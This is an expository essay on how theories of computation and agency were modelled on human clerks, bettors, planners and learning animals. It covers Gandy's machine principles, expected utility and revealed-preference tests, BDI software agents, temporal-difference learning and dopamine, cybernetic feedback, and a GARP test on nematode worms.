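Shagrir objects that Gandy's principles do not cover every finite machine. His counterexample is a neural network he designed for the *n*-queens problem, which is to place *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that none can attack another. The network has one node for each square, with the value 1 if the square holds a queen and 0 if not. At each step, a node's new value depends on a weighted sum of the values of all the other nodes.

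The network needs 64 nodes and 8⁴ = 4,096 weights for eight queens, and 10,000 nodes and 100 million weights for a hundred. Whatever limit we set on the size of a neighbourhood, a large enough board will exceed it, so the network violates local causation. Yet each step uses only multiplication and addition, and computer scientists would readily call the network a finite machine. Shagrir concludes that Gandy described at best a subclass of finite machines, and suggests that this may be why Gandy's analysis never became the standard account of machine computation.

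The objection shows that Gandy's theorem does not cover such a network, so our confidence about the network must have another basis. The objection does not count against the machine version of the thesis, because a clerk with enough paper could do the network's sums.

One reply draws on Sieg, who treats a "Gandy machine" as a mathematical definition that captures generally accepted features of parallel computation. A network that violates the principles then falls outside the definition and does not refute it. Shagrir also concedes in a note that some computer scientists, such as David Harel, apply the thesis only to machines that somebody could build, and that for them Gandy's analysis does capture machine computation. This seems right for the queens network. On a large enough board, signals from the most distant nodes could not arrive within a step of fixed length. An engineer would have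 to add up the inputs in stages, and each stage could then respect local causation.

Other counterexamples come from physics. Copeland and Shagrir describe machines that would compute more than any Turing machine by completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The simplest takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so all its steps together take no more than two seconds. It could determine whether any given computer program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. It first writes 0 on a particular square, then runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the square holds the correct answer.

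Such a machine would need parts that speed up without limit, which Gandy's assumption about the speed of light rules out. In 2001 Davies described an alternative for a world that obeys Newton's laws, in which each machine builds a smaller and faster copy of itself. Signals in this design have a maximum speed, but the machines can be arbitrarily small. Gandy said he regretted that his fourth principle did not apply to Newtonian physics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed.

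Einstein's theory of gravity causes a subtler problem. Some solutions to its equations allow one computer to run forever while a second travels for a finite time and reaches a point where the first computer's entire endless run is in its past. The first computer runs a program and signals the second if the program stops. If no signal has arrived by the end of the journey, the second computer prints 0. Both are ordinary digital computers, and neither breaks Gandy's limits on size or speed. Copeland and Shagrir trace the problem to Gandy's sense of "deterministic", in which each state determines the next. If the program never stops, the first computer has no last state that could determine the second computer's answer, although the initial set-up still determines it.

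Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open question whether real-world physics allows any machine of this sort. In a later paper on the idea that the universe is a computer, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak argue that Gandy's argument fails and that his thesis is best seen as an empirical hypothesis. If they are right, facts about spacetime could refute Gandy's claim about physical devices but not the human version of the thesis, because no clerk finishes an infinite calculation. Such facts would not refute Shagrir's statement of the machine version either, because his finite machines must finish in a finite number of steps.

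### The same functions, possibly at a different cost

As far as anyone knows, the change of model did not alter which functions count as computable. A human computer with unlimited time and paper can compute every function that a Turing machine can, so if the machine version of the Church-Turing thesis is true, human computers and finite machines compute exactly the same functions. Gandy's theorem establishes the machine version for a large class of machines, and the lack of counterexamples supports it for the others.

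Nobody could safely have assumed this result in advance. If machines that update many parts at once had turned out to compute more, Turing's answer to Hilbert would still have been correct. But "computable" would have meant a larger class of functions for machines than for human computers, and engineers would have learned much less from Turing's impossibility proofs about what they could build.

The result also covers only which functions a machine can compute, not how long the computation takes. The extended Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that a Turing machine is never drastically slower than any other device. Under this thesis, if a device solves a problem in *T* steps, a Turing machine should need at most *T* raised to some fixed power, such as *T*³. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether the thesis is true depends on the laws of physics, and researchers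 still disagree about whether quantum computers refute it.

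## Theories of agency drawn from people who choose and plan

Two standard formal accounts of agency also began with people. Expected utility theory started from a person placing a bet, and the belief–desire–intention architecture, a design for software agents, started from a person making a plan and keeping to it. Theorists kept some features of each activity and dropped others, as Turing had with the clerk.

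### From bets to expected utility

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by looking at how they would bet. He thought that people bet all the time. Someone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run. But such a choice depends on what the person wants as well as what they believe. Someone who turns down a bet on rain may doubt that it will rain, or may not care much about the prize.

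When the chances in a lottery are known, a person's choices can show how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than Bangkok, and to Bangkok than Amsterdam. We offer the person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until they do not mind which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so if we give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. These numbers are called utilities.

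In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences among lotteries must be like for such numbers to exist. They used four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
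4. Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, this stays true when we replace both with lotteries that have the same chance of giving some third thing, C, instead.

The *expected utility* of a lottery is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together:

EU = sum of *p* · *u*

An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, for example, has an expected utility of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, so the traveller should prefer Bangkok, which has a utility of 0.75. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if we can assign utilities so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

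The chances in these lotteries are given in advance, as they are in roulette, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to judge the chance of rain for themselves. Ramsey had already proposed axioms for this harder case but gave no full proof. The version most economists know comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In Savage's theory, an act is a list of what will happen in each possible state of the world. For example, walking without an umbrella means a comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable, wet one if it rains.

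Savage used preferences among acts to recover beliefs as well as desires. Suppose you would rather win a prize if it rains than if two fair coins both land heads, but would rather win it if a single coin lands heads than if it rains. You must then think the chance of rain is between 1/4 and 1/2, and bets on longer series of tosses would narrow the range further. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and utilities that are fixed once we choose a zero and a unit.

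### What happened to the bettor

The finished theory describes a ranking of options rather than a person placing bets, so anything that has such a ranking could in principle satisfy the axioms, just as a Turing machine can be made of any material. The theory also leaves out some things that matter to actual gamblers, such as suspense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that a lottery whose prize is a ticket for another lottery is worth the same as a single draw with the same overall chances, and an agent who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates that assumption.

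Savage idealised more heavily than Turing, and his agent has none of the limits on perception and memory that Turing kept for his clerk. The agent ranks every possible act, where an act is a way of assigning outcomes to states. With three outcomes (very comfortable, comfortable and miserably wet) and two kinds of weather, there are nine acts to rank, but with ten outcomes and ten states there are ten billion. Some of them make no sense, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll on a dry day.

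The utilities that a representation theorem assigns to the traveller summarise their preferences, and the proof does not imply that the traveller multiplies or adds anything. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so we cannot use the numbers to determine whether one person wants to see Cardiff more than another does. The theorem also does not establish that anybody satisfies the axioms, or that they should.

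Many philosophers have hoped that representation theorems would play a crucial part in explaining what degrees of belief and desire are, a view Meacham and Weisberg (2011) call "characterizational representationalism". If this view is right, a theorist can find out what a system believes and wants from its preferences alone, without knowing how it works inside. But according to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probabilities and utilities derived from Savage's theorem may not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and a different formula might fit the same preferences and be closer to the agent's psychology. Real beliefs and desires are still usually the best explanation when preferences fit the axioms, according to the encyclopedia. That inference is plausible for people, because we already know they have beliefs and desires.

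### From human plans to software agents

Expected utility theory does not account for having already made a decision. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct part in human reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the train to see a friend on Friday. She already wanted to see the friend and believed the train would run. Once she has decided, though, she no longer reconsiders the trip every morning. She buys a ticket and turns down a dinner invitation for Friday evening. This saves her a lot of thought, but she may also keep to the plan when it is no longer a good one.

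In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) built software on the same three attitudes. Their main example is a system for managing the planes arriving at an airport. Its beliefs are a record of its surroundings, which it needs because no single reading measures the wind everywhere. Its desires are information about its objectives, which may conflict, such as landing one plane at 19:00 and another at 19:01, and getting as many planes as possible onto the runway.

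Decision theory needs only beliefs and desires, and would have the system recalculate the best action whenever something changes. But conditions may change again before the system finishes calculating. Ordinary programs have the opposite fault, since they run to the end without checking whether their task is still worth doing. Rao and Georgeff therefore added intentions to beliefs and desires, as a third record that holds the system's current course of action. The system reconsiders that course only when something significant happens.

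Rao and Georgeff argued that a system needs intentions when it can observe only part of its surroundings and those surroundings change about as fast as it can calculate. Like Gandy's, their argument does not rely on machines being like people. It is fairly convincing for an airport, but it gives no reason to expect intentions in a system that has plenty of time or whose surroundings do not change.

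The formal theory describes the system's options as branching trees of possible futures, one for each wind speed the system believes possible. Each tree contains every path the plane could fly. The desired paths are the ones that arrive on time, and the intended paths are the best of those, for instance the ones that use the least fuel. In the simplest version, the system's beliefs and desires are all-or-nothing.

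The program itself runs in a loop. Suppose that it is handling a plane due to land at 19:00, and a new wind report implies that the plane will be two minutes late. One cycle would go as follows:

1. The program reads the wind report from its queue of events and lists the stored plans that apply, such as flying faster or taking a shorter path.
2. It deliberates and selects one of them, say flying faster.
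3. It adds this plan to its intentions.
4. If the plan calls for an action now, the program carries it out, in this case by issuing an instruction to speed up.
5. It adds anything that has happened outside in the meantime to the queue.
6. It drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, along with any that have become impossible. If a stronger headwind has put 19:00 out of reach, it gives up the intention to land the plane then.

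The loop then starts again. The designer decides how readily the program drops an intention. Rao and Georgeff describe three types of agent. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent gives up a commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one also does so when its desires change. The part of their system that put the planes in order was single-minded. It kept to a landing sequence until it believed that all the planes had landed or that the next one could not meet its landing time. A decision theorist would have made it recalculate the whole sequence after every change in the wind.

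The ideal version of the architecture assumes that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions include all their logical consequences. Rao and Georgeff note that the proof procedures this requires are not computable, so no computer can run it. Their practical version stores only simple facts about the present, with no "or" or "if" in them, and relies on plans that people wrote in advance. They reported that a system with these restrictions, with up to seventy or eighty agents, was running in trials at Sydney airport on live radar data.

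According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model formed the basis of much of the research on autonomous agents for thirty years. It appealed partly because people find it easy to write programs in terms of beliefs and plans. In a simulation of air combat, programmers represented pilots' reasoning with plans instead of FORTRAN rules, and the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This is good evidence that the concepts suit programmers, but weaker evidence about how pilots think. The concepts fit the software because programmers used them to build it.

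### Testing the theory on buyers

Decision theorists can test expected utility theory on the people it was modelled on. The weakest test is whether a person's choices fit any stable set of preferences. Theorists could apply it, for example, to someone who buys tea and coffee on two occasions, at different prices.

| Price of tea | Price of coffee | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Bundle bought |
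|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each purchase looks reasonable on its own, but no single stable preference fits both. In the first, the buyer chose (2, 4) when they could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more tea, so presumably they like coffee. If they would rather have more than less, we can infer that they prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). By the same argument, the second purchase implies that they prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4).

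The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind. A buyer reveals a preference for one bundle over another by choosing it when the other costs no more, or through a chain of such choices connecting the two. GARP requires that a buyer who has revealed a preference for A over B never chooses B when A is cheaper. Choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some well-behaved utility function. The buyer's tastes can be odd as long as they are consistent.

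Economists usually measure how badly someone violates GARP with the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Roughly, it is the largest share of the buyer's budget that we can treat as available to them without their choices contradicting each other. The tea and coffee buyer scores 0.8 because each time they spent 10, when the bundle they seemed to prefer on the other occasion cost only 8.

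Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on a large panel of Dutch households. Each person made 25 decisions, dividing tokens between a blue account and a red one. Only one account would pay out, with equal odds, so each decision was a choice under risk. The computer drew a new budget line at random for each decision. One line might allow 100 blue tokens, 50 red tokens or a mixture such as 50 blue and 25 red, so each extra red token meant giving up two blue ones. The 25 decisions form 300 pairs to compare, so a person who chose carelessly had many chances to contradict themselves.

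Consistency varied markedly between and within social groups. In the 2011 version of the study, Choi and colleagues found that men were more consistent than women and younger people more consistent than older ones. People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This association held after the researchers accounted for income, education and family structure, and it hardly changed when they added past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test. Consistent people may manage their money better, but the association could also arise because having money to manage makes people more consistent.

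Choi and colleagues argue that choices cannot count as purposeful if no utility function fits them. That seems too strong. Someone who wants as much money as possible but sometimes misreads the graph has a clear purpose and can still violate GARP. Foolish choices can also satisfy GARP perfectly. Someone who put every token in the blue account in all 25 rounds would never violate it, even though the red account sometimes offered twice as many tokens at the same odds.

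Researchers have since given the same kind of test to worms and language models. The test needs only a record of choices, so researchers can use it on anything that chooses.

### The Allais choices

A person can pass the GARP test and still violate expected utility theory, which also requires independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

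| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 because they would rather have $2,400 for certain than run even a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 4, because they will probably win nothing in either case and the larger prize seems worth the slightly greater risk.

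No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Let the utility of $0 be 0. If Lottery 2 is better than Lottery 1, then *u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33 · *u*(2,500) + 0.66 · *u*(2,400), so 0.34 · *u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33 · *u*(2,500). If Lottery 3 is better than Lottery 4, then the opposite holds, and 0.33 · *u*(2,500) is greater than 0.34 · *u*(2,400). The two pairs of lotteries differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and both lotteries in a pair pay the same on those tickets, so by independence those tickets should not affect which lottery is better.

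One way to defend the theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is painful in a way that winning nothing in Lottery 3 is not. If we count "$0 with regret" as a separate outcome, the contradiction disappears. But if we can redescribe outcomes without limit, nothing an agent does can count against the theory. For example, we could make the tea and coffee buyer's choices consistent by saying that the buyer wanted "(2, 4) on Monday" and "(4, 2) on Tuesday".

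Other theorists have changed the axioms instead. In 2013 Lara Buchak replaced Savage's version of the independence axiom with a weaker one and added a function that represents how willing a person is to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad. Her theory permits the Allais choices without redescribing the outcomes.

### Simon's objection and the normative reply

Simon objected to the model of the person, not just to one axiom. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described the "economic man" of traditional theory, whose knowledge of his surroundings is "at least impressively clear and voluminous", whose preferences are stable and well organised, and who can calculate which available action will get him the most of what he wants. Simon doubted that real people or firms were much like this. He had presented a 1953 version of the paper as a model of choice by organisms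 with limited computational ability.

Simon's alternative uses an aspiration level, a boundary between what is satisfactory and what is not. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer of at least $300,000. The seller does not need a list of every possible offer, a probability for each one or a fine scale of utilities. They may also accept $310,000 and miss an offer of $330,000 that would have come the next day. Simon called this "satisficing" and thought people had to do it because information is costly and the consequences of many decisions are impossible to know, according to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*.

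In effect, Simon wanted to keep the kind of limits that Turing kept and expected utility theory drops. Rao and Georgeff also kept such a limit by giving their agents too little time to recalculate everything.

Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that the axioms concern how people ought to choose. If so, the Dutch households and the Allais choices only show that people fall short of the standard, as they do when they make mistakes in arithmetic. The reply works best for transitivity. Suppose someone will swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C enough to then pay $10 to swap C for A. After three trades they have A again and $10 less, and a trader could repeat this until the person ran out of money. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump. This gives us some reason to expect agents to become more consistent where somebody is ready to exploit them, but little reason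 where nobody offers the trades.

The other axioms are harder to defend as standards. Many people find independence compelling in the abstract and still see nothing irrational in the Allais choices. Completeness requires a person to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it isn't obvious that a reasonable person must have a view. Theorists defend or attack these axioms by asking what people would accept after thinking it over. People are therefore still the model for the theory, but theorists now test it against people's considered judgments about choosing rather than their actual choices.

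The normative reply defends expected utility theory only as a way to prescribe choices, but economists also use it to explain and predict them, as Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. A theory of agency is supposed to describe how agents behave. A standard that people often fail to meet cannot do this without a further account of when and how they fail.

### Why a buyer's mistakes are harder to set aside

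Turing could ignore the clerk's errors because the rules determined the correct entry. No such rules determine what the tea and coffee buyer should choose. Neither purchase is wrong on its own, and we can't tell by comparing them which one was a mistake, whether the buyer's tastes changed in between, or whether the buyer had any settled taste.

An economist who wants to treat some of a buyer's choices as errors must first decide what the buyer really prefers, and the main evidence for that is the choices themselves. The efficiency index does not solve this problem, because it measures how consistent the purchases are with one another, not how far they are from what the buyer really prefers.

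## Theories of agency drawn from animals that learn and regulate themselves

Expected utility theory does not explain how an agent comes to have its preferences. Psychologists who studied animals asked how experience leads a creature to seek some things and avoid others. Computer scientists turned the psychologists' answer into *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods by which a program learns from rewards. In the 1940s a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer instead explained the pursuit of goals by feedback. Both theories drew on living things and came to cover machines too.

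### How surprise drives learning

Around 1900 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn by trial and error to escape from puzzle boxes. His law of effect states that animals become more likely to repeat actions that led to something pleasant and less likely to repeat those that led to something unpleasant. As Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, the law let theorists condense most of what an animal learns about the world into how desirable an outcome is. In the same period Ivan Pavlov studied how animals learn to respond to a signal that comes before food.

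In the late 1960s Leon Kamin showed with rats that an animal can fail to connect a signal with food even when the two occur close together. Psychologists had at first assumed that occurring close together was enough. Suppose a rat has already learned that a tone predicts food. If the experimenter now switches on a light together with the tone and gives the same food as before, the rat learns almost nothing about the light, even though it comes before the food every time. Psychologists call this *blocking*, because what the rat knows about the tone blocks learning about the light.

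In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains blocking. In a simplified form, it is:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the value of a signal, meaning how strongly the animal expects a reward after it, and ΔV is the change in that value after one trial. The reward that arrives is λ, and the reward the animal expected is ΣV, the sum of the values of all the signals present. The difference λ − ΣV is the *prediction error*. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one trial moves the value. It combines the full rule's separate terms for how noticeable the signal and the reward are.

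With α = 0.5 and a reward of 1, three trials with the tone and a fourth with both signals go as follows.

| Trial | Signals | Expected reward | Error | Tone afterwards | Light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | tone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | tone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | tone and light | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

On the fourth trial the remaining error is 0.125, so each signal gains 0.0625. The two values then add up to 1, the error is zero, and the rat learns nothing more about the light from further trials. If both signals had been present from the start, each would have gained 0.5 on the first trial. The rule also predicts that a bigger reward will restore learning. If the experimenter doubled the food on the fourth trial, the error would be 1.125 and the light would gain 0.5625. Later experiments confirmed that changing the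 amount of the reward can "unblock" learning.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event and cannot represent what happens within it, so it cannot easily explain a result that Pavlov had already described. If a tone predicts food and the experimenter then repeatedly presents a light followed by the tone, without food, the animal starts to respond to the light. Under the rule, a tone with a value of 1 and no food gives an error of −1, so the light's value should fall to −0.5.

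### From trials to moments

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to events that unfold in time. Their method, *temporal-difference learning*, updates a value at every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value. The learner's present situation, or state, is s, and s′ is the next state. The reward received on this step is r, and α is again the learning rate. The value V(s) is an estimate of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81.

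The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It compares two successive estimates, so the learner can learn before the final outcome. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value suddenly rises and the rise was predictable, the states before it were undervalued. In Pavlov's case, suppose the tone has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, and γ = 0.9. When the tone follows the light, the light's value becomes 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 1 − 0) = 0.45, even though no food has arrived.

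The same error can guide action by making a program more likely to repeat what it did just before a positive error and less likely to repeat what it did before a negative one. This is a numerical version of Thorndike's law. A state can be anything the program can distinguish, including a position on a board. Programmers used the method to train programs that played backgammon and chess at master level, and many later systems are based on it.

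### Back to the animal

Researchers applied the equations to biology again in the 1990s. Wolfram Schultz had recorded the activity of single monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice should have come.

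Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the temporal-difference error follows this pattern. To see why, we can assign the juice a value of 1 and ignore discounting.

| Event | r | V(s) | V(s′) | Error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | burst |
| Expected juice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no change |
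| Expected juice missing | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | drop |

The match is impressive because Sutton and Barto had not designed their algorithm to explain these neurons. But only 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons responded this way. To get the timing of the drop right, Schultz and colleagues also had to assume that the brain keeps a separate signal for each moment after the light, and they said virtually nothing was known about how it represents a stimulus for so long.

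Later experiments tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking procedure with rats and stimulated their dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about a cue they would normally have ignored, as they should if dopamine acts as a prediction error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that dopamine responses in monkeys also closely followed the calculated error at each step of a task with several steps.

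Other findings fit the reward prediction error account less well. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons differ by the region they project to, and that many show nothing like a reward prediction error. Dopamine also responds when a reward changes in kind but not in value, and it plays a part in learning without reward. Edward Tolman and others had shown decades earlier that animals can learn without reward, for example by exploring freely. Theorists can accommodate some of these results by adding value functions. Other theorists have proposed that dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction, including predictions of reward.

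An experiment challenges the idea that animals learn a fixed amount from each trial. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. Nineteen mice waited 60 seconds between trials and nineteen waited 600 seconds. The mice with short waits needed 94 trials on average to learn, excluding two that never learned, while the mice with long waits needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned after about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the mice with short waits and 3.6 in the mice with long waits.

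A modeller could reproduce this by making the learning rate α ten times larger for the mice with long waits, but standard temporal-difference theory doesn't explain why α should depend on the wait. Burke and colleagues prefer a model called ANCCR, in which the animal looks back from each reward to what came before it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes dopamine in this model as conveying that one event caused another, rather than that a prediction was wrong.

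The two accounts predict different results when a mouse that expects a reward after a tone also gets extra rewards without the tone. If the mouse learns by looking back from each reward, the extra rewards should weaken the association whether or not another signal announces them, because no tone came before them. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened it more, and concluded that the mice were predicting forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers another explanation, in which the mice treat the two signals as equivalent, so for them an announced reward still follows the same signal, and the question remains open.

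Whether animals use temporal-difference learning will matter more to neuroscientists than to engineers. A backgammon program that uses the algorithm plays just as well if no brain does, and its success is no evidence that animals learn the same way. Turing's definition would not have applied to Hilbert's problem if he had been wrong about how clerks calculate, but temporal-difference learning is useful even if it does not describe the animals that inspired it.

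### Purpose as the correction of error

Reinforcement learning explains how behaviour changes over many trials, while the theory of feedback explains how a system reaches a goal on a single occasion. Feedback theory came partly out of the Second World War. Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then wrote a short essay on purpose in general.

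In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not what the object is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement heads towards no final condition, and nor does a gun, because people can fire it at random.

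The definition covers machines, but it was based on human action. When we decide to drink from a glass of water, we choose the purpose, not the individual muscle contractions, which follow automatically. Rosenblueth and colleagues took this to be a physiological fact about voluntary action and the reason the concept of purpose is worth keeping.

Rosenblueth and colleagues explained purpose by *negative feedback*, in which an object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. Suppose a torpedo is 8 degrees off course. If each correction removes half of the remaining error, the error shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings past its course by more every time, and the error goes from 8 to −12, 18 and −27. They noticed the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back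 of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass to drink, his hand swings more and more widely as it approaches his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

Some purposeful behaviour also involves prediction. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that people might differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

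Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow recognised that organisms and machines differ in structure, with organisms made largely of proteins and other large molecules and machines mostly of metal. But they had found no difference in kind that would require separate methods for studying the behaviour of the two, and they left open whether one exists. They also rejected the idea that engineers simply copy animals, since no known animal rolls on wheels or transmits by radio.

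A definition based on behaviour alone makes the goal hard to identify. If a torpedo steers by the sound of engines, its behaviour fits both the goal of reaching a ship and the goal of reaching the source of a noise. We say it was aiming at the ship because we know what its designers wanted. If it follows a noisy decoy, an observer who knows nothing about the designers has no reason to call that a mistake. Turing's clerk had written rules that determined what counted as a mistake, but for the torpedo, at best the designers' intentions determine this.

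### Tomasello's sequence from fish to people

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, uses feedback to explain how agents evolved. Nature cannot equip an organism in advance for every situation it might meet. Some organisms therefore have goals, decide how best to pursue them in the situation at hand, and check whether their behaviour is working. Tomasello distinguishes four kinds of agent among the ancestors of human beings:

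- **Goal-directed agents (early vertebrates)** act, perceive the result and adjust until what they perceive matches the goal.
- **Intentional agents (early mammals)** can also hold back an action and imagine several possibilities before choosing, like a rat that looks back and forth where a path divides.
- **Rational agents (early apes)** can also monitor how they are deciding, for example by noticing that they lack some information and going to find it.
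- **Agents with shared agency (early humans)** can form a goal together with a partner, and each holds the other to their part in it.

Each new kind adds a level of control over the ones below. In the ape, for instance, one feedback loop governs movement, a second governs the choice between movements, and a third governs how that choice is made. The kinds differ in how an organism controls its behaviour, but not necessarily in how complicated the behaviour looks. A spider's web is intricate, but a spider that builds it by a fixed routine has less control over its behaviour than a rat that hesitates before acting.

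Tomasello requires more of an agent than Rosenblueth and colleagues required of a purposeful object. He accepts that machines with feedback can behave much like agents, but thinks living agents attend more flexibly to whatever helps or hinders their goals. His sequence follows only the lineage that led to humans. Shared goals came last in that lineage and depended on everything before them, but this does not establish that they must, since we cannot tell from one lineage which steps were necessary and which were accidents of its history.

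### A worm that passes the economists' test

Nematode worms fall outside Tomasello's sequence because they are neither vertebrates nor good candidates for deliberation. One species, *C. elegans*, is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) nevertheless gave it the GARP test, which checks whether a set of choices could come from maximising some utility function.

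The worms chose between two kinds of bacteria, one of which lets them grow somewhat faster. Each worm sat in a small chip at the border between two streams of liquid, each carrying one kind of bacteria. A clamp held its body while its head swung freely between the streams. Worms swallow by contracting the throat, so the researchers recorded the contractions electrically for 12 minutes and counted the number in each stream.

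Katzen and colleagues treated these contractions as money that the worms spend on food. If the bacteria in a stream are twice as dense, each contraction brings in twice as much food, so the price of that food is halved. They tested 203 worms with seven combinations of densities, and therefore seven sets of prices. About half the worms had been trained by spending the previous day on a plate with both foods. Both groups usually preferred the better food, the trained worms more strongly, but when the better food was dilute enough, both ate mostly the other one.

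The average choices contained no violations of GARP in either group. But Katzen and colleagues calculated that a worm choosing at random would also have had an 87 per cent chance of passing. They therefore considered a stricter test with eleven price combinations, which a random chooser would pass only 6 per cent of the time. They used a curve fitted to the existing data to predict what worms would choose in this test, rather than running it on worms. The predicted choices passed with a probability of at least 98 per cent.

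The shape of the curve guaranteed that it would satisfy GARP. The worms made a larger share of their contractions in a food when it became relatively cheaper, and Katzen and colleagues proved that any chooser who does this consistently never violates GARP. The tea and coffee buyer from the earlier example did the opposite, spending 20 per cent of the budget on tea when it was the cheaper drink and 80 per cent when it was more expensive. A worm that follows the curve cannot make this mistake, even if it never compares bundles or remembers earlier choices.

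The worm seems to follow the curve simply by changing how long it keeps its head in each food, since it swallows at about the same rate in both. Katzen and colleagues recorded a neuron called AWC, which can cut a head swing short, and found that it responded when the food got worse. Its activity did not correlate with utility, preference or the value of the food. They recorded only one of the twelve pairs of neurons that sense food, so a signal for utility could exist elsewhere, but the behaviour does not require one.

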